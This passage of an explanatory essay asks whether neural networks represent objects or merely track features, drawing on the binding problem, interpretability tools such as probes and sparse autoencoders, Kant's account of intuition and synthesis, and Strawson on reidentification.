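# Tracking Features or Representing Objects: How to Tell Which a Neural Network Does

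## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Some of these numbers reliably rise and fall with something in the input, such as the presence of red, a curved edge, or the name of a city. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, often describe these numbers as representations of things. Philosophers have usually required more before granting that anything represents an object. Immanuel Kant, whose eighteenth-century account still shapes much of the debate, held that a mind must combine what the senses give it before it can represent an object at all. The question is whether anything inside a neural network meets a requirement like this, and how an observer could tell.

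Two simple scenes show the difficulty. Scene A contains a red square and a blue circle, and scene B contains a blue square and a red circle. A system has four detectors, for red, blue, square and circle, and each outputs 1 if its feature is anywhere in the scene and 0 if not. Both scenes produce the same outputs: 1, 1, 1, 1. Every detector is correct, but no person or later stage of the system can tell from these four numbers alone whether the square or the circle is red.

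*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a scene's feature code as the list of features present in it, and its object code as the list of feature combinations present.

| | red | blue | square | circle | red square | red circle | blue square | blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scene B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

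The object code determines the feature code, since anyone who knows that a scene contains a red square knows that it contains red. The feature code doesn't determine the object code, because seven different object codes share the feature code 1, 1, 1, 1: the two scenes above, four scenes with three of the combinations, and one scene with all four. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in an internal state Z as I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z), where O is the object code and H is uncertainty in bits. This is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the combinations. If scenes A and B are equally likely and no others occur, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the four detectors' outputs leaves it at one bit, so their binding information is zero.

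*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces the puzzle in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear represented only as a "bag of features". In 1977, the philosopher Frank Jackson raised a version of it against the adverbial theory of perception, on which seeing something red is a way of sensing, "redly", with no inner item that is red. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, the theory gives the same description of someone who sees a red circle and a green square as of someone who sees a green circle and a red square, because both sense red-and-green-and-round-and-square-ly.

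One repair is to add detectors for position, but a position can be assigned to the wrong object like any other feature. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) gives the example of a square at the top and a triangle at the bottom. Detectors for square, triangle, top and bottom are all active, and they would all still be active if the shapes were swapped. The other repair is to have a detector for every combination of features. This separates scene A from scene B, but the number of detectors grows quickly. With the eight colours and eight shapes that Huang and colleagues use in one of their tests, 16 feature detectors become 64 combination detectors, and adding eight sizes would make it 512. A red-square detector of this kind also can't count, because two red squares set it to 1 just as one does. Huang and colleagues avoid that problem by stipulating that no two objects share exactly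 the same features, with location usually distinguishing objects that are otherwise the same. This is convenient for measurement, but it rules out by definition the important case in which two objects that are alike change places.

### Three questions that run together

The question "Does this state represent the cup?" can mean at least three different things, and a yes in one sense does not imply a yes in the others.

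The most basic question is whether the state represents something or only correlates with it. A state tracks a condition in the world if it varies reliably with that condition, whether or not anything uses the state. A strip made of two metals tracks temperature because it bends as the room cools, even on a shelf. In a thermostat, the same bending closes a switch and lights the furnace, and the builder gave the strip that job because its bend varies with the temperature. The strip can also fail at that job, since a candle held under it would keep the furnace off in a cold house. For reasons like these, the philosopher Fred Dretske treated the thermostat as a very simple user of representations, though whether so little is enough is debatable.

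Scientists use "representation" in stricter and looser senses. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues sort the word's uses across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy by what they require: that a state carry information, that the information be useful or in a usable format, or that the system actually use it. In the loosest sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They do not rank the senses, since each suits some kind of research. But a reader who doesn't know which sense a paper uses can easily mistake a correlation for something more. It is safer to call the correlation "tracking" and to keep "representation" for a state that stands for something, that the system uses because it stands for that thing, and that can be wrong.

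A state that represents something may still represent only features. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and people call them edge detectors. Baker and colleagues point out that, on correlation alone, such a cell could equally stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two things in the world, or a bit of texture. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, similarly notes that the whole region responds strongly to a photograph on a monitor, and that this response alone does not show whether the region detects scenes, edges or images on computer screens. Experimenters narrow the options by breaking the stimulus into simple parts. But representing "there is a boundary here" still does not pick out a thing that has the boundary. Cohen (2024), in *On locational sensory individuals and spacetime*, distinguishes registering that "redness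 is happening" from attributing redness to some individual, and the four detectors do only the first.

A further question is whether a state represents an object as such, meaning as one thing that has several features. Consider a camera that turns to follow the brightest spot in a dark yard. If the spot is a lantern, the state that steers the motor arguably stands for that lantern. But nothing in the camera represents the lantern as one thing that is both bright and square, or that will still be there after someone blows it out.

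A person can usually keep track of one of two identical cups while someone slides them around each other, if the shuffling is slow enough. Colour and shape don't help her tell the cups apart, and neither cup stays where it was. If she notices a chip in the rim of the cup she is following, she attributes it to that cup and not to the other. The case matters because a list of features may not settle how many things there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Object* reports that many people believe there could be two exactly similar spheres, whereas two exactly similar properties of being spherical would seem to be one property.

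One might reply that she is following places, and that the places have the features. Some philosophers have held this about vision generally. Cohen objects that we see a thrown baseball as one thing that moves from here to there, and that a region of spacetime cannot move, because it is its position. His objection is about how perception presents the world, so it would hold even if motion were an illusion.

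### Two senses of "object"

In everyday English, an object is a bounded physical thing, such as a cup or a baseball. Philosophers also use the word much more broadly, for anything a judgement can be about. The entry *Object* quotes Ernst Tugendhat, who takes an object to be whatever the subject of a simple sentence can stand for, so events and numbers count as well as cups. Bertrand Russell used the word "term" in an equivalent way and counted even a chimera as one.

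In the wide sense, even red, the standard example of a feature, is an object, because "Red is a warm colour" is a judgement about red. The difference between object and feature must then lie in the role an item plays in a judgement. The object is what the judgement is about, and the feature is what the judgement attributes to it. Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from engineering. In their framework, what counts as an object depends on the level at which one describes the scene, so "human" can be a feature, in a list with "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", or an object whose features include "mammal" and "bipedal".

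For models of images and video, the narrow sense is mostly enough. Language models call for the wide sense, because a text may mention a woman called Anna, a treaty and the number seven, and a competent reader has to keep track of which facts belong to which. Greff and colleagues deliberately extend "object" to include spoken words, categories and goals. Some tests don't apply to everything in this wider sense. For example, a test in which one object passes behind another and reappears can use a cup but not a treaty.

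### Inside a network, and the tools for looking

A network consists of units, loosely modelled on neurons, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Researchers also treat the activations at a given point in the network as a single list of numbers, which they picture as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones, and nobody chooses what the units in between will respond to.

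Most large language models and many vision models are transformers, which process their input as pieces called tokens. Each token has its own list of activations at every layer. In text, a token is usually a word or part of a word. Vision transformers cut an image into small squares called patches and turn each patch into a token. Many add another token that belongs to no patch and whose activations serve as a summary of the whole image.

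Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network scores the tokens available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. A patch in one corner of an image can therefore hold information about a cup in another corner.

Patches make the two scenes easier to tell apart, since a network can register red and square at the same place. But they don't fully solve the problem, because a large square covers many patches, a single patch may contain parts of two objects, and a patch is in any case a region of the picture, not an object in it.

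To find out what the activations contain, researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the input from the activations alone, such as whether a red square is present. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Success on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, as Huang and colleagues say of their own probes. Baker and colleagues note that the output of the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing, so a very powerful probe may succeed by doing processing that the network never does.

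In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. Common forms are ablation, which removes a component's contribution; patching, which copies in activations from a run on a different input; and steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction. For example, a researcher could copy activations from scene B into a run on scene A and see whether the answer to "What colour is the square?" changes from red to blue.

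Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that networks store information in overlapping patterns across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these patterns. It rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set, and it learns that set by being trained to reconstruct the original activations from the sum. How finely it divides the activations depends on the experimenter's settings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field has no principled way to choose between coarse and fine divisions.

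Researchers also call these patterns "features", but they use the word for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and parts of circuits among them. The word also covers properties of the input, such as being red. Williams and colleagues recommend using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state, and its content, which is what the state stands for. "The model has a cup feature" may mean that someone has located a vehicle or that someone has attributed a content to it, and evidence for the vehicle is much easier to get.

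### What a label claims

Suppose someone runs a few thousand photographs through a vision model, finds a pattern that is active on nearly all the pictures with cups and on few others, and labels it "the cup". The photographs support only the label "cup-like features present". The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, written for interpretability researchers, raises the same issue by asking whether a model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. Calling the pattern "the cup" also implies that the network treats the blue colour and the handle as belonging to one particular cup and not to the jug beside it, that it would use a separate state for a second cup, and that it would treat the cup as the same one after someone had turned it round. Each of these can be false even if the pattern correlates perfectly with cups in the photographs.

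The difference matters in practice. Suppose a language model reads notes on two patients, one diabetic and one allergic to penicillin. A probe may recover both names and both conditions from the model's activations without error, and it would do so equally well if the model had matched each condition to the wrong patient. A safety check that only detects "penicillin allergy" therefore does not identify which patient is allergic.

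Philosophers disagree about how much representing an object takes, and one experimental result can meet a lenient standard but not Kant's, so anyone who wants to classify such a state has to choose a standard first. The first test is whether the network uses the state, since there is little reason to think that a state it ignores represents anything, however well a probe reads it. The second is binding, or whether the network assigns each feature to the thing that has it. The third is sameness, or whether it treats a thing as the same across views and over time. The last and most demanding test is whether the network can bring the thing under general concepts, combine those concepts in new ways and use them in judgements about it.

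## Kant's standard: intuitions, concepts and the unity of an object

Kant set out his standard in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), which scholars cite by page number in the first (A) and second (B) editions. At A320/B376–7 he classifies what he calls representations. His word, *Vorstellung*, is broader than "representation" as defined above, because it covers any discrete mental state, including states that stand for nothing.

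### Sensation, intuition and concept

For Kant, a sensation "relates solely to the subject as a modification of its state", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* translates him. When someone picks up a warm tin plate, the warmth is a sensation insofar as it is only a change in how she feels. Conscious representations that relate to an object are cognitions, which Kant divides into intuitions and concepts. An intuition is singular and relates to its object immediately, like her awareness of this particular plate in her hands. A concept is general and relates to objects through a mark, which is a characteristic that many things can share. When she thinks of the plate as round, she uses a mark that coins and wheels also have.

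The encyclopedia suggests that location in space and time makes an intuition singular, since no two objects of experience can be in the same place at the same time. This fits Kant's view that space and time are the forms of intuition, so that everything we sense appears to us at some place and time. Scholars disagree about whether an intuition can also represent its object through marks unique to that object, or whether any use of marks makes a representation a concept.

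For Kant, the understanding, his name for the faculty of concepts, can use concepts only to judge. Tolley (2017), in *Kant on the place of cognition in the progression of our representations*, explains that in a judgement a concept serves as a predicate under which the thinker brings another representation of an object. To have the concept *round*, a thinker must therefore be able to judge that something is round, not just respond to roundness.

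For Kant, knowledge needs both intuitions and concepts: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind" (A51/B75). By "content" he means the object that intuition supplies. Writing about AI most commonly uses "intuition" in a different sense. *Beyond "Hallucinations" (2025)*, for example, calls language models intuitive because they match patterns quickly and without deliberate reasoning, which a system could do without having intuitions in Kant's sense.

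### What animals are acquainted with

Kant places animals in a condition between bare sensation and full cognition. The *Logic* that his student Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled in 1800 lists the degrees of cognition in ascending order: representing something, representing it with consciousness, being acquainted with it, cognizing it, understanding it, having insight into it and comprehending it. To be acquainted with a thing is to represent it in comparison with other things, both in how it is the same and in how it differs. According to the passage, animals are acquainted with objects but do not cognize them.

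Kant illustrated the difference in an essay of 1762. The philosopher Georg Friedrich Meier had argued that an ox has a distinct concept of its stall because its representation of the stall includes the door. Kant replied that the ox may represent the door clearly without recognizing it as a mark of the stall. Golob adds in *What Do Animals See?* that the ox would behave differently in a stall with no door, and that the sight of the door may excite it or make it anxious. But the ox does not grasp having a door as a feature shared by many stalls and by many things that are not stalls.

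Acquaintance can still be fine-grained. McLear, in *Animals and Objectivity*, compares it to the skill of people who very reliably sort newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to say fully what they go by. He also gives the example of the coloured-dot plates used to test for colour blindness. A viewer can use the colour of the dots to pick out a numeral without attributing the colour to the numeral as a property. So a creature may rely on a feature to tell things apart without ever representing the feature as belonging to anything.

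This may not all be Kant's own doctrine. In *Erkenntnis in Kant's Logical Works*, Sommerlatte (2018) compared Jäsche's list with the handwritten note it is based on and found that Jäsche added the remark about animals. In the note, Kant says that he cognizes what he both understands and is acquainted with. Sommerlatte accepts that Kant denied animals understanding, and argues that Kant must also deny them consciousness, because he makes all consciousness depend on a self-consciousness that animals lack. McLear disagrees, citing B414–15, where Kant says that consciousness has infinitely many degrees and that drawing any distinction requires some consciousness.

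### The argument at B137

Kant argues briefly at B137 that acquaintance is not enough. McLear reconstructs the argument as three premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows.

1. To cognize is to relate given representations to an object in a determinate way.
2. What counts as an object is that whose concept unites the manifold of a given intuition.
3. Uniting representations requires one consciousness that combines them.
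4. Therefore the unity of consciousness alone establishes the relation of representations to an object, and makes them cognitions.

The first premise limits the argument to cognition. McLear takes cognition to include awareness of what makes things alike or different, which the ox and the chick sorter lack. If he is right, the argument leaves open whether a creature can have some lesser relation to an object without meeting the conditions that follow.

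The second premise defines an object as whatever one thinks of the "manifold" as belonging to. The manifold is the variety that an intuition contains, such as a grey patch, a curve and some warmth. In a private note, Kant gives the example of a plate that is round, warm and made of tin. The plate is an object because in representing it one thinks of these properties as combined, but the properties themselves are not objects. The four detectors for red, blue, square and circle supply a manifold, but nothing unites these features in an object.

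For the third premise, Kant relies on a claim in §15 of the *Critique*, that the combination of a manifold can never come to us through the senses. The senses can deliver grey, round and warm, each at its place and time, but Kant says the understanding has to represent them as belonging together. Whatever combines them must itself be unified. If one person sees that something is round and another feels that something is warm, neither is aware of a warm, round plate, and nor are the two together. Kant calls this unity apperception, a subject's capacity to attach "I think" to each of its representations and so treat them all as its own.

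Commentators dispute whether the argument is valid. One difficulty is that the unity of consciousness is only necessary for uniting a manifold in the third premise, but in the conclusion it alone establishes the relation to an object, which sounds like a sufficient condition. Someone who imagines a blue horse also unites blue and horse in one consciousness, even though no horse is there. For machines, it is safer to conclude only that a system that never combines features as belonging to one thing does not cognize an object.

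### Three steps of combination

Kant's general word for this combining is synthesis. In the first edition (A98–110) he divides it into three.

Apprehension is running through the parts of what the senses give and taking them together as parts of one intuition, as when someone's gaze passes over a plate from rim to rim. Reproduction keeps or brings back the earlier parts when the later ones arrive. Kant's example is drawing a line in thought. Someone who lost the first stretches while drawing the next would never have a whole line. Recognition is taking what one now brings back to be the same as what one thought a moment ago, under a concept that unites the series. In Kant's example of counting, someone who forgets that she reached the total by adding one unit after another does not grasp it as a number.

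A concept works as a rule in recognition. Kant says that anyone who recognizes something as a body must also represent it as extended. Such rules keep the features one attributes to an object from being haphazard. If a feature doesn't fit, the thinker has to give up either that feature or the classification.

Kant contrasts synthesis with association, in which the mind links representations because they have often occurred together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020) gives the example of a person who associates chicken soup with illness because she only had it when ill. She links the two because of her history, without judging anything about the soup. When she judges that the soup is salty, she presents saltiness as belonging to the soup, whoever tastes it.

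The same entry reports that commentators disagree about whether the three steps can occur separately. Some hold that apprehension, reproduction and recognition always occur together. Others, including Lucy Allais, think that the first two belong together and that recognition may be optional. If the second group is right, a creature without concepts could still gather the parts of a thing and retain them.

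### What persists through change

The rules of synthesis include a few very general concepts, which Kant calls categories. Substance is the most important of them here. Suppose a green leaf turns brown. To represent this as a change in the leaf, one has to represent a single thing that was first green and is now brown. Otherwise one represents only some green and later some brown. Kant's substance is what persists while its states replace one another.

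Kant's doctrine of substance, in its strictest form, is about matter, whose total quantity he thought constant. He gives the example of a philosopher who worked out the weight of smoke by subtracting the weight of the ashes from the weight of the wood. A cup is not a substance in this sense, because it can be destroyed. For cups and leaves, the useful idea is the looser one of a thing that has properties and persists when they change.

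According to McLear, a creature without the category of substance could represent redness there now, but not redness as belonging to something that exists there. A creature without the category of cause would also be limited in reidentifying things. It could not work out that the rose blooming today is last week's green vine, because it could not appeal to what connects the earlier state to the later one.

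The concept of causation also lets us distinguish the order in which we see things from the order in which they happen. In Kant's examples, someone looking at a house may see the roof first and then the ground floor, and someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it first higher up and then lower down. Both have successive perceptions, but only the person watching the ship perceives successive events, since the parts of the house were there all along. Whenever the camera pans, a video model likewise has to distinguish changes in the view from changes in the scene.

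### Does intuition already need concepts?

Kant's readers agree that cognition in the full sense needs concepts, but they have argued for decades about whether intuition needs them too. The answer affects what we should require of a machine.

Conceptualists, including John McDowell and Hannah Ginsborg, read Kant as holding that a sensory state relates to an object only because conceptual capacities have already shaped it. Their main texts include B137 and B161. In the latter, Kant says that even perception depends on a synthesis that stands under the categories. McDowell also argues on philosophical grounds that perception must already have the kind of structure that judgements have. Otherwise it could cause beliefs but not justify them, like a headache, which simply happens to a person and cannot give her a reason to believe anything about the world.

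Nonconceptualists, including Robert Hanna and Allais, hold that intuition can present particular things to a subject that has no concepts. They can point to a letter in which Kant says that judgement turns a concept into cognition of an object, but that an intuition's reference to an object in general does not come from judgement. They also argue that if we form concepts by reflecting on what intuition gives us, as Kant says, intuition can hardly depend on our first applying those concepts in judgements. This argument works well against readers of Kant who think every intuition involves a full judgement, but less well against those who think it involves only a concept that guides the imagination. Several conceptualists have moved to the second position.

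Animals are the hardest case for conceptualists. A cat adjusts its leap as the mouse moves. Golob argues that anyone who denies that the cat perceives the mouse as being over there must identify some non-spatial sensation that varies just as finely with distance and angle, and that there is no plausible candidate. The best conceptualist reply is that rational minds differ from animal minds in every respect, including perception, so what suffices for a cat shows nothing about how humans perceive. That reply may successfully defend the conceptualist reading of Kant, but anyone who gives it accepts that some creatures represent the world in a way the human standard does not describe, and a network might be more like them than like us.

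McLear distinguishes objective states from "objectual" ones. A state is objective if it presents something other than the subject's own condition. It is objectual if it presents an object in Kant's demanding sense, a persisting bearer of properties with causal powers. In his view, animals have objective states but not objectual ones. An animal that sees a coloured sphere is aware of a continuous expanse of colour at a certain place. It picks out such particulars by continuity (each traces a single path through space and time) and cohesion (its parts stay next to one another). These principles leave some questions open, such as whether the animal sees one thing or two when a plant grows from a rock, and McLear doubts that there is always an answer.

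McLear also disagrees with nonconceptualists such as Hanna about error. Hanna thinks an intuition can be correct or incorrect. McLear denies this, because Kant places illusion in the judgement rather than the intuition. On McLear's account, an intuition is a relation to something present, and it supplies the standard by which judgements are right or wrong. Golob replies that grey parrots see the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, and that bamboo sharks see illusory squares. Anyone who explains human illusions as misrepresentation should say the same of the parrot, which makes no judgements.

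The dispute affects whether intuitions count as representations in the sense defined earlier, which requires the possibility of error. As McLear understands intuitions, they are not representations, although judgements about their objects are.

### What each reading asks of a machine

Kant discussed people, and occasionally animals. The standards below are extrapolations from his readers' positions, and none of these readers proposed them for machines.

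| Standard | What a network would have to have | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualist | Features combined under rules that the network also uses in judging | Following a cup perfectly, if no concept plays a part |
| Nonconceptualist | A state for each particular thing, as located somewhere outside the system | A signal that a feature is present, with nothing to tell one bearer from another |
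| Objective but not objectual | Features grouped by place, continuity and cohesion | A state that carries information only about the system's own condition |
| Objectual | Features attributed to a bearer that stays the same while they change | A moving cluster of features that counts as a new thing when its colour changes |

The same result can meet the standard in one row and fail the standard in another. Suppose a video model keeps a separate state for each of two identical cups while someone shuffles them. A nonconceptualist has good reason to say that the model represents two particulars. A conceptualist would leave that question open until someone shows that the model can also make judgments about each cup.

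Golob separates three senses of "object" in Kant's texts, which gives another way to grade the results. In the least demanding sense, an experience is of an object if it distinguishes particular things from the subject's own states. He thinks three-dimensional space centred on the perceiver is enough for this. A stronger sense requires a distinction between an order in the thing and an order in the views of it, as with the ship and the house. The strongest requires marks that are recognized as general and linked by inferences that hold because of the thing and would hold for anyone else who met it. Someone who claims that a network represents objects in Kant's sense could say which sense the evidence supports.

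### A feature direction is more like a mark

Suppose a direction in a network's activations corresponds to being a cup. It is active for each of two cups in one photograph and for cups in thousands of others. This generality makes it more like a mark than an intuition, in Kant's terms. The comparison is interpretive because it relies on only one part of Kant's account.

Using a concept also requires judging. A direction that is active whenever a door is in view, and that changes what the network does next, gives the network roughly the ability Kant grants the ox. To count as a concept in use, the direction would have to help the network judge that a particular thing has a door, and the network would have to treat having a door as a property that other things could have too.

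A network's output doesn't show whether this happens. Seo (2024), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, considers a classifier that outputs 1 when an image contains a human face and 0 when it doesn't. The 0 could mean "this image does not have a human face", which denies a predicate, or "this image has a nonhuman face", which affirms a negative one, and Kant counts these as different forms of judgement. The judgement's quantity is also unclear, because the 1 could apply to this image, some images of the kind or all of them. Seo concludes that people supply the form of the judgement when they put the number into words.

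This is right about isolated outputs, but a person's nod is just as indeterminate. The nod gets its form from what the person goes on to infer from it, and one could check what follows from a network's output in the same way. If the network treats "nonhuman face" as implying that there is a face, but not "no human face", there is some reason to assign its output one form over the other.

Parts of a transformer can resemble Kant's three syntheses without performing them. Attention resembles apprehension because it gathers information from many patches, and stored activations resemble reproduction. But the average that attention computes can mix the red of one thing with the squareness of another as easily as it can combine two features of the same thing. To call it synthesis, one would have to show that it gathers features because they belong together, which tests of binding try to find out.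 Richard Evans and colleagues instead built a program, the Apperception Engine, to Kant's specifications from the start.

How a network learned a link between two features does not settle how it uses that link now. A Kantian sceptic could object that a network only ever associates, since training strengthens links between things that have occurred together, but the same reasoning would apply to people, who learn that stones are heavy by lifting them. A better test is whether the network drops the link when a particular object doesn't fit it. Suppose a model trained almost entirely on red strawberries is shown a blue one. If it reports red, the association has overridden the evidence of this strawberry's colour. If it reports blue and still classifies the object as a strawberry, it has at least distinguished what is usual in strawberries from what is true of this one.

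### Looking for an intuition in an image model

If feature directions are too general to be intuitions, the obvious candidate in an image model is the activation at a single patch. It would count as singular because it depends on a particular place in a particular image, and as immediate because it doesn't pick out that place by a description. But it would at best be an intuition of a region of the picture.

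Another candidate is the group of activations that corresponds to one thing in the image. Its singularity is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose someone photographs a cup, replaces it with an exact duplicate and photographs that from the same spot. If the two image files are identical, the network's activations will be identical too, so nothing in the network distinguishes one cup from the other. The same is arguably true of a person who blinks while the cups are swapped. On a relational view like McLear's, that doesn't matter, because the cup in front of her makes her intuition singular, not anything inside her head.

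This answer also applies to the network, but it applies too widely. A light meter pointed at a lamp owes its reading to that particular lamp, yet nobody thinks the meter has an intuition of it. Causal origin can fix which thing a singular state is about, but it doesn't make the state singular. To call the network's state singular, we would want the network to treat two indistinguishable cups in one image as two, and information about one cup, such as a chip in its rim, to affect only how the network responds to that cup.

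Location might make a representation singular, as it seems to for Kant. Vision transformers give each patch a code for its position, but "third row, fifth column" applies equally to every image, so the code by itself is general. Together with the present input, it works more like the word "here", which picks out a different place on each use. But Kant argued that space is an intuition and not a concept partly because there is only one space, and all particular spaces are parts of it. The third row of one photograph and the third row of the next are not parts of any whole that the model represents. A robot or video model that kept one map as its camera moved would come closer to Kant's single space, and would also have a use for the distinction between things and its own changing views of them.

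Most image models also receive a stored picture rather than the scene. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether seeing a cup in a photograph counts as seeing the cup, and the question is much the same for networks.

### Can a text-only model have anything like an intuition?

Kant writes in the *Critique* that thoughts without content are empty, and that adding an object in intuition to our concepts is as necessary as bringing our intuitions under concepts. This seems decisive against a text-only model, which has never seen, touched or heard anything its words are about.

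A language model does, however, receive tokens from outside, one after another, and each is a particular item at a particular position, such as the seventh token of a text. If receiving a token is enough like having an intuition, the intuition is of words. The model could then represent a sentence with a subject and a verb as an object in Kant's sense, yet not represent Paris as an object when the sentence is about Paris.

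Kant says at A19/B33 of the *Critique* that thought must ultimately refer to intuitions, but that it may do so indirectly, by means of marks. People constantly think this way. Nobody alive has seen Julius Caesar, for example, but we can think about him through a chain of writing that began with someone who did. One could say that a text-only model is at the end of the same chain. The difficulty is that Kant adds "in us". A historian who reads about Caesar has seen other men, but the model has been given nothing except text.

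Several recent papers take the negative side. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object (2026)* uses Kant's own terms, describing the concepts of language models as severed from human intuition. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models (2025)* similarly argues, though without Kant, that nothing in the process that produces a model's output includes an experience of the world, so the model learns how people describe things rather than the regularities in the things themselves. The paper considers the reply that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states, which language models plainly have. It answers that whether those states are systematically related is a separate question from whether they are about the world.

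*Large Language Models Understanding (2025)* makes the worry more precise. In its example, the inhabitants of two worlds share no concepts but happen to use the same vocabulary, with the same probabilities that one word will accompany another. A model trained on those probabilities could not determine which world its words were about, but an inhabitant could, having learned words and concepts together. Worlds that different may never produce the same statistics for a whole language, but Kant had a smaller example that doesn't depend on such a coincidence. The parts of a left glove and a right glove stand in the same relations to one another, yet neither glove fits the other hand. Kant concluded that we grasp the difference only through intuition.

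*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* focuses instead on concepts, and argues that a model cannot acquire them from its training data. The paper is replying to the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend the view that a model's outputs have meaning. As a contrast, it describes Lucy, who acquires a concept of the mathematician Peano just from reading a page about him, and can combine it with her other concepts in beliefs and intentions. So text can be enough to give a new concept to someone who already has others, but this leaves open whether it could supply the first ones. Kant would say that it could not, since he thinks all concepts, even the categories, depend on reflection that starts from intuition.

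The case on the other side usually starts from experiments, some of which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* reviews. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found an internal representation of the state of the board, and when they altered it, the model's behaviour changed. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that models in the Llama-2 family arrange places and times along simple directions in their activations. The review cautions that such a mapping does not show that the model represents the thing mapped, because models can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property.

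These results are good evidence that prediction can produce an ordered manifold, but much weaker evidence that any object is given. In Othello, the moves fix the position completely, so a transcript leaves out nothing that matters to the game, but the same isn't true of text about cities. If researchers recover a map of cities from a model's activations, its mirror image would preserve every distance, just as a left glove has the same measurements as a right one. The map's orientation comes from the researchers' probe, which was trained on real coordinates.

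None of this applies directly to the many current models that also take in images. For those models, we have to ask the same question as for image models, and also whether the word "cup" and a picture of a cup lead to the same internal state.

### If consciousness drops out

Almost every part of Kant's scheme involves consciousness. He defines cognition as a conscious representation, and his account of an object at B137 depends on the unity of consciousness. There is no agreed way to tell whether a network is conscious, so anyone applying Kant's standard to networks has to drop the consciousness requirement or replace it.

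Leaving consciousness out of Kant's account may matter little for intuition. McLear notes three places where Kant allows for unconscious intuitions. If Sommerlatte is right that animals, on Kant's view, have no consciousness, and if they are still acquainted with objects, then Kant accepted acquaintance without consciousness. A machine that tells things apart, compares them and acts on the difference would then be less foreign to his account.

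The third premise of B137 is weakened more. On that premise, round and warm belong to one plate because they are brought together in one subject. The natural functional replacement counts features as united if a single process can use them together, for example to answer a question about one thing. But a single process could use all four detectors' outputs together without uniting red with the square. The replacement therefore has to require that the system bring features together *as* features of one thing. It then serves the same purpose as premise two, but doesn't explain what makes such uniting possible, which Kant wanted to do.

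Current models also may not meet the functional version. *Six misconceptions about large language models (2026)* grants them functional understanding, which it describes as roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs or phenomenal consciousness. The lack of unified beliefs would be the bigger problem for a Kantian who no longer requires consciousness. If a model answers one question as though the cup were blue and the next as though it were red, with no tendency to detect the conflict, there is no single point of view, conscious or not, to which the blue and the handle both belong.

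Dropping consciousness also changes what it means to follow a rule. For Kant, a person who recognizes a body is at least tacitly aware that she must represent it as extended and would be mistaken not to. A network can behave as the rule requires without any such awareness. The nearest substitute an experimenter can look for is correction, in which the network revises either the feature or the classification when the two conflict. Seo argues that no definitive criterion could verify that a machine has implemented a function like judgement, and that fluent language can make it seem to have one even when important parts are missing. This is a good reason to examine how the network arrives at its corrections as well as what it says.

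## Choosing how much to demand: Strawson, Quine, Evans and Burge

Later philosophers kept Kant's question about what it takes to represent an object, but most gave up his theory of synthesis and asked instead what a speaker or an animal must be able to do. P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine and Gareth Evans set the requirement high, while Tyler Burge sets it much lower and holds that many animals meet it. The order below runs roughly from most to least demanding, though Quine is stricter than Strawson in one way, because he ties representing objects to having a language.

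### Strawson on placing features and picking out things

Strawson described a very simple language, which he called feature-placing, with sentences like "Snow is falling" and "There is water here". Each reports that a feature is present somewhere, without picking out a thing that has it. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, says its vocabulary consists of words like "this" and "here", the present tense, and words for features. The language has no plurals, no negation and no way to say that something is the same one as before. It can't include nouns such as "cat" and "apple", because to use them properly a speaker has to tell one cat from two, and the same cat from a different one.

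A speaker of this language could say "snow here" on Monday and again on Tuesday, but she could not ask whether Tuesday's snow is Monday's snow or a fresh fall. She does have some of what she would need to ask this. If she finds snow on the roof and in the yard, the difference between the places would later let her distinguish two patches of snow.

Strawson holds that a speaker who refers to a particular thing must have criteria of distinctness and reidentification, which means knowing what would make something a different one and what would make it the same one again. In *Individuals* (1959) he argues for this from the fact that we don't observe things continuously. Suppose a woman leaves a cup on her desk and comes back after lunch. If she could never count the cup, the desk or the room as the ones she left, she would have no grounds for thinking she had come back to the same place. Her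 morning and her afternoon would each have a separate space, and it would make no sense to ask whether the cup in one was the cup in the other. Strawson concludes that anyone who thinks of the world as one system of space and time must accept that some things continue to exist while unobserved.

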